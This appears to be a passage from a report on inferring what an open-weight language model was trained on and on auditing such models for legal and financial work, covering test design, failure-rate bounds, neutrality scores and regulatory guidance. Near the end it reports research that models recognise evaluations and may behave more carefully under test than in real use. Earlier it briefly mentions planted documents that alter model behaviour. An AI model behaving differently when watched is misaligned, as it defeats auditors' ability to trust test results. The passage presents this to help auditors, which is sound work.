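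Positive results are much more convincing. On one novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ended, the method found nothing except the copyright notice and popular quotations. The probabilities for the novel's own text were more than a trillion times lower than the threshold, a gap far too large for differences in date or style to explain. The method also works when the developer has disclosed nothing. Cooper and colleagues found memorised passages from some of the books in early DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, and concluded that these models had very likely been trained on at least parts of those books.

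A memorised passage doesn't show which copy the model learned from. Phi 4 hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could reproduce Bible verses and a Barack Obama speech quoted in one of them, presumably from other sources. This would be very common in law. If a model reproduces a limitation statute printed in a judgment, it may have learned the statute from a government website without training on the judgment. The judge's own description of the facts is a better test because it is less likely to appear elsewhere.

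Short passages are also misleading because a model can reproduce them without having trained on them. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages about 24% as often when the text was not in its training data as when it was. A ten-token ending in a contract could be even easier to predict. Exact matching also misses memorized passages that the model reproduces with one word changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends the measurement to these cases.

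### Working backwards from the weights

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to recover unknown training data from a model's parameters, whereas the other methods start with a document or collection that the tester already suspects was used. Their method needs the model before and after fine-tuning, and a large set of public documents to choose from. It calculates how fine-tuning changed the parameters and how training on each candidate document would change the original model. It then selects documents one at a time so that, together, they would move the parameters in the direction of the actual change.

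In one test, a small model had learned from 10,000 examples to sort news articles into four topics. The method picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages, none from the real training data, and used the fine-tuned model to label them. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80% of articles correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. In another test, with a Llama model fine-tuned on web documents, the chosen text lowered perplexity to 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random text and 2.0 for the real data.

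The output is a useful substitute for the training data, but it doesn't show what the data were. In the Llama test, the chosen documents were barely more similar to the real ones than randomly selected documents were, by the team's own measures. If the method picked a set of court judgments for a legal model, that would suggest the developer had fine-tuned the model on something with a similar effect, not that it had used those judgments.

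The method also can't recover a pre-training corpus, because pre-training starts from random parameters and involves far more text. It may be more useful for checking whether a high legal score comes from legal exercises in post-training instead. Some developers publish both a base model and its post-trained version, so an investigator could examine whether the difference between the two looks like the effect of such exercises. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large legal model.

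### Document, collection or share

An outsider can sometimes prove that a model was trained on a particular document, or a copy of its text, but can almost never prove that it wasn't. The proof requires a long, distinctive passage that the model can reproduce, so it mostly works for famous or widely copied documents. No current test can reliably show whether a model was trained on an ordinary contract.

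A tester can often tell whether a developer trained a model on a particular collection if the tester has enough similar documents that the developer couldn't have used. A legal publisher or a bank with years of unpublished research can do this more easily than a law firm that has only public judgments.

The share of legal text is the hardest of the three to infer, although it matters most to the domain-text explanation. Tokenizer analysis gives percentages for the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. In their survey of data mixing, Chen, Miao and colleagues describe generating a lot of text from the model, measuring the proportions of different subjects in it, and using a data mixing law to estimate the proportions in the training data. An outsider would have to assume that a law fitted to other models also holds for this one. Post-training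 would probably also distort the estimate, because it changes what a model writes.

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate the mix of data used to fine-tune a model by comparing its weights before and after. In their best results, their estimates of each share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, which are both small, old models. If the method worked as well on large models, it might show that about a third of the text used to specialise a model was legal. It couldn't distinguish a general corpus with 1% legal text from one with 10%, because the errors are too large and because a model trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with.

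## Predicting and auditing a model whose training data are unknown

A firm that can't find out how much legal text a model was trained on can still measure how well the model does the firm's own work, which matters more to most buyers than the training data. If the corpus were published, the firm could measure this with less work and answer a few questions that it can't answer through testing.

### What a published corpus would add

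Knowing the training data would mainly help a firm decide what to test. If Moonshot published the corpus behind Kimi K3, a firm could count the statutes and judgments in it by jurisdiction and year. It might find plenty of English and Californian law, very little from Scotland and almost nothing from 2026. It would then write most of its test questions about Scottish law and recent changes. Without the corpus, the firm has to spread its questions over every jurisdiction it works in and find the gaps by trial and error.

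The dates would also help to predict where the model will give outdated law. Suppose a state cut its time limit for contract claims from four years to three in January 2026. A corpus ending in 2025 would contain only the old limit. One ending in mid-2026 would contain both, but pages with the old limit would probably far outnumber pages with the new one, because old web pages stay online for years. Models do better on facts that appear in many documents, so a model trained on the later corpus might well answer "four years" even though the corpus included the new statute.

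A firm could also search the corpus for benchmark questions, a legal publisher's commentary, or text planted to change the model's behaviour. A few planted documents can be enough to do this.

A sceptic could reply that a buyer has to test the model anyway, because nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its corpus. The invented biographies that small models failed to learn are one example. The Thomson project is a better one, because Thomson Reuters knew exactly what it had added to its Qwen models. Chen and colleagues, who built the Thomson models, report that they didn't at first expect skills outside law, tax and journalism to improve. Nobody would have predicted from a list of the training examples that the large model's score on long documents would rise from 53.0 to 74.6 in the first stage of training, which was meant to change only its political values.

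Knowing what a model was trained on can't replace testing, but it can help a buyer decide what to test first. Ai2's PDF filters, for example, give a buyer of Olmo 3 reason to try a balance sheet early, while someone buying Kimi K3 has no such hint.

### Predicting scores without the data

A buyer can make a rough prediction from published scores before writing any tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, general benchmarks predicted medical rankings well once the models had the same practice. Legal rankings may be similarly predictable when the models differ a lot in overall ability.

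General scores are much less useful for choosing between leading models. Chen and colleagues ran ten large models on ten legal tests and nine general ones, using the same software and prompts. For the eight models that Thomson Reuters hadn't trained, the general and legal averages have a correlation of about 0.6, but the legal averages range only from 73.3 to 78.3. A line fitted to the general scores typically misses a model's legal average by about 1.4 points, while guessing the mean legal average for every model would miss by about 1.6.

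Scores on single tests are even harder to predict. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest general average of the ten models (79.2) but the lowest score on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (55.5). DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the third-lowest general average (73.8) but scored 83.1 on Harvey's test. Kimi K3 was the best of the ten at understanding contracts but scored only 61.4 on legal questions from users, where every other model scored above 84. A gap that large on one test may come from how the model formats its answers or from a fault in the set-up, but a general score would not predict it in either case.

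A model's loss is another source of predictions. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) measured the loss of 90 public models on text from tens of thousands of websites. For each site, they calculated how strongly the models' losses correlated with their benchmark scores, which didn't require knowing what the models had been trained on. They used these correlations to choose training data, and in tests with small models, the chosen pages worked as well as pages chosen by one of the best existing filters.

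An outsider could use the same correlations to predict a new model's score on a legal test. They would take models with known scores on the test, find the texts on which a low loss goes with a high score, and then measure the new model's loss on those texts. This takes little computation, and the new model never has to answer a legal question.

The prediction assumes that the new model follows the same pattern as the old ones, and post-training can easily break that pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' study, perplexity predicted scores after the models had been given the same practice, so loss is probably better at predicting what a model could do after such practice than what it can do on release. Loss also can't predict gains like Harvey's, which came from training Kimi K3 to carry out assignments. But if a model scores far higher on LegalBench than predicted from its loss, a buyer has a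 reason to check for leaked questions or for practice on similar ones.

### Auditing a model step by step

Suppose a law firm wants to run Kimi K3 on its own computers to read commercial leases and list the deadlines in each. It could sensibly order its audit broadly as in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026. That guidance doesn't formally apply to law firms or to generative AI, but its advice on testing is still useful here.

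The firm should begin by writing down what the model will do and what counts as a failure. A single average score would mix failures, such as a missed deadline, with lesser flaws, such as a clumsy summary. The firm could draw on a framework published in November 2026 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank might record what a system should and shouldn't do, who may use it, which data it may access, and when a person has to review its work or suspend it. If the firm later uses the same model for questions about limitation periods, it needs new tests, because finding a date in a lease is a different skill from recalling one from a statute.

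Next, the firm builds a private test from leases signed after the model's weights came out. These leases can't have been in the training data, but most copy old templates, so their wording isn't entirely new. Lawyers should write down the correct deadlines before they see the model's answers, because a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive.

If the model will also answer questions about the law, the test should include rules that changed recently, with each question asked once without documents and once with the new statute in the prompt. If the model in the invented example above answers "four years" only when the statute is missing from the prompt, it is out of date, and search software can correct it. Better search won't help a model that still answers "four years" with the new statute in the prompt.

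The firm should then break down the test results by jurisdiction, document type and year. If nine leases in ten were English and the rest Scottish, a model could score 95% overall while getting 99% of the English leases right and only 60% of the Scottish ones. A training corpus with little Scottish law could produce this gap, and the overall score would not show it.

The firm can run the same test on a fully open model, such as Olmo 3, whose training data it can search. If both models miss a question about a rule of Scottish law and Olmo's corpus barely mentions that rule, the rule is probably rare in public text, and the firm should supply the statute. The comparison will also show how much accuracy the firm would give up by choosing Olmo, though it can't explain why Kimi K3 does better.

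Using the same questions for both models also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose Kimi K3 got 255 out of 300 right and Olmo 3 got 240. If they had answered separate sets of questions, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With the same set, the firm can ignore the questions that both got right or both got wrong. If Kimi K3 alone was right on 25 of the rest and Olmo 3 alone on 10, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in sixty.

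To check for memorised answers, the firm can change the notice period in a lease or remove the lease altogether. A model that still answers "sixty days" is relying on memory or on what leases usually say. The firm can also remove the facts from multiple-choice questions. With four options, guessing would score about 25%. If the model scores 45%, either the wording of the options gives some answers away or the model saw the questions in training, and in both cases its score with the facts included overstates how well it reads.

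A model needs testing again after any later fine-tuning, including on skills that the fine-tuning wasn't meant to affect. When Chen and colleagues edited the large Qwen model and trained it on preferences to change its political values, its score in adversarial safety testing fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Their own check during development had found that refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Later training brought the adversarial score back to 93.4, but the finished model was still worse than the original Qwen at coding (39.9 against 43.9) and on a set of robustness tests (60.3 against 66.7). A firm that uses a model to read leases may not care about coding, though Chen and colleagues think weaker coding could also hurt agents that have to use a computer.

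They describe this kind of forgetting in large models as subtle and gradual, so it is easy to miss. During training they tracked it on about 10% to 15% of the examples in a set of benchmarks, and they kept a separate, larger collection of tests for the final results. The firm can likewise set aside part of its private test until the fine-tuning is finished.

With open weights, nobody else can change the downloaded file, so the test results stay valid until the firm changes its prompts, its search software or the kind of lease it handles. After any such change, the firm should repeat the test. Once the model is in use, the firm should also have a lawyer check a random sample of the model's work, because nobody complains about a missed deadline until the date has passed. If the failure rate has risen to 3%, a check of 100 leases has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

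### How many tests are enough

Suppose the model lists every deadline correctly in 300 test leases. This doesn't prove that it never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

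The firm can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 leases a year, up to 100 could still have a missed or wrong deadline. When no test fails, this upper limit on the failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of tests.

| Failures | Tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
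| 3 | 300 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the 300 leases come equally from ten jurisdictions, each has only 30. A model that fails on none of the 30 could still have a failure rate of almost one in ten in that jurisdiction. The firm should therefore test more leases from the jurisdictions where it has the most work or the most reason to worry.

The tests also have to be independent. Ten questions about each of 30 leases give 300 answers, but a badly scanned lease can make all ten answers about it wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same lease is 0.2, the 300 answers give only as much information as roughly 107 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2.8%. The firm also needs new leases after changing its prompt. If it finds three failures, rewrites the prompt until they disappear and runs the same 300 leases again, the clean result doesn't justify a 1% bound.

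The bound covers only cases like the ones tested. Three hundred correct answers about English office leases are only weak evidence of how well the model would handle Scottish farm tenancies.

### Behaviour that legal and financial tests miss

A model can do well in law and still give slanted answers on politics. This matters to a fund that wants a summary of the risks of a conflict over Taiwan, or to a law firm preparing an asylum claim. Chen and colleagues scored their ten large models for political neutrality as well as for legal skill:

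| Model | Average of ten legal tests | Political neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397B (the starting model) | 73.3 | 51.5 |
| Snowdon, large (Qwen after realignment) | 72.7 | 85.3 |
| Thomson, large | 78.4 | 97.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.1 | 91.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.1 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.1 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.3 | 82.8 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both from Chinese companies, are two points apart in law but more than 57 apart in neutrality. A buyer therefore can't predict a model's neutrality score from its law score or its developer's country. Models from the same developer also differ; the smaller Qwen model that Thomson Reuters started from scored 78.5.

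The team measured the realignment with Perspective Bench, a set of prompts on geopolitically contested topics. Five language models judge each answer on six criteria, a majority vote decides which way it leans, and the results are combined into a single score from 0 to 100. When the models answered without reasoning first, realignment raised the scores of both the large and the small Qwen by roughly 75 points. In the main neutrality results, where the models reasoned first, the gains were 34 points for the large model and 13 for the small one. Reasoning may account for part of that difference, so an auditor should test a model in the mode the firm will use.

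These numbers warrant caution because the judges are language models and may share a slant, which their majority would then rate as neutral. Perspective Bench also comes from the project that produced Snowdon, and the team used the benchmark's scores when choosing the final versions, which may have inflated the gain. Still, a rise from 51.5 to 97.3 is too large to dismiss, and the legal tests did not show what needed fixing.

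The Qwen models had already been through their developer's post-training, so the scores don't show that Qwen learned its slant from its pre-training text. Chen and colleagues suspect that values of this kind come mainly from post-training, which would explain why some preference training and an edit that needed fairly little compute could change them so much.

Other effects of pre-training are harder to remove. Islam and Zaman cite work by Minder and others (2026), who found that models given different pre-training still differed after identical post-training. They also cite *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), which found that models did worse on text from a different period than their training data, and that fine-tuning didn't make up for this. This is a particular concern in law, where a firm that fine-tunes an older model on a few thousand recent leases may teach it the current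 drafting style without updating its knowledge of the law. Chen and colleagues mention early research in which safety features built in during pre-training resisted later changes, but they see little reason for a developer to make harmless features similarly resistant.

Auditing is also harder because some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and others showed models a mixture of test prompts and records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Newer models are probably better at it. Recognizing a test is unlikely to affect whether a model can find a date in a lease, but the model might handle unsafe requests or sensitive politics more carefully than it would in real use. Auditors can reduce the problem by putting such questions inside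 ordinary-looking client matters and comparing the test results with a sample of real use.

### What supervisors expect of banks

In their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and its two partner agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a supplier's code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model, including the data behind it, and to keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. They also accept that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than examining its theory. For an open-weight model, a bank could do most of this through an audit like the one above, but it could learn about the pre-training data only from what the developer has published or from the methods in the previous section.

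However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider the technology new and fast-changing. They leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems through its own risk management. The guidance is also unenforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) said in the bulletin announcing the guidance that it planned to request information about banks' use of generative AI.

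By June, supervisors had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The OCC's November framework, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, now gives its examiners a structure for these questions. It advises them to judge risk by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can make payments may therefore be riskier than a powerful model that only drafts internal documents.

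Morrison Foerster list provenance among the factors a bank could consider when classifying a system's risk. They also list the origin and representativeness of data among the subjects the bank's data governance might cover. The framework sets no new requirements for banks, so undisclosed training data don't rule a model out. A bank could reasonably respond with more testing and closer human review. It may have no other option with a downloaded model, since it usually has no contract that lets it demand more information from the developer.

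The closest EU counterpart is the European Central Bank's guide to internal models, which the ECB (2026) last updated in June. It has sections on machine learning and on the involvement of third parties. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the machine-learning section is meant to ensure that such models are adequately explainable. But the guide covers only the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, so it wouldn't normally apply to a language model that reads contracts.

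Rules on technology risk are more relevant to such a system. The *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), from the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets, points financial firms to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers testing, incident recovery and risks from outside technology suppliers. The authorities consider this law and the AI Act together a solid basis for dealing with highly capable models.

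Most of the banks sampled in ECB workshops on AI for credit decisions and fraud detection relied on systems they had developed themselves and used outside products only selectively. They may depend more on outside models for reading documents, because building a competitive model for that from scratch would cost far more.

### What professional rules ask of lawyers

The main national guidance for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. It applies the ABA's model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, to generative AI. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and can't do, but doesn't have to be an expert in the technology or know what text the model was trained on. The lawyer remains responsible for the work, including any citations in a court filing that the model invented.

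Confidentiality is a stronger reason to care about how a model learns. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what its users type. A downloaded model running on the firm's own computers sends nothing to the developer. But if the firm fine-tunes the model on client files, the model might reveal one client's information to lawyers working for another. The ABA warns about this risk even for tools that only one firm uses.

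How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a tool that summarises many contracts. A lawyer who has checked its summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate doesn't necessarily have to review every remaining contract by hand. A firm that had tested its lease reader on 300 leases could make the same argument for similar leases, but it would still have to decide whether a failure rate of up to 1% is acceptable when a single missed deadline can make a client lose its lease.
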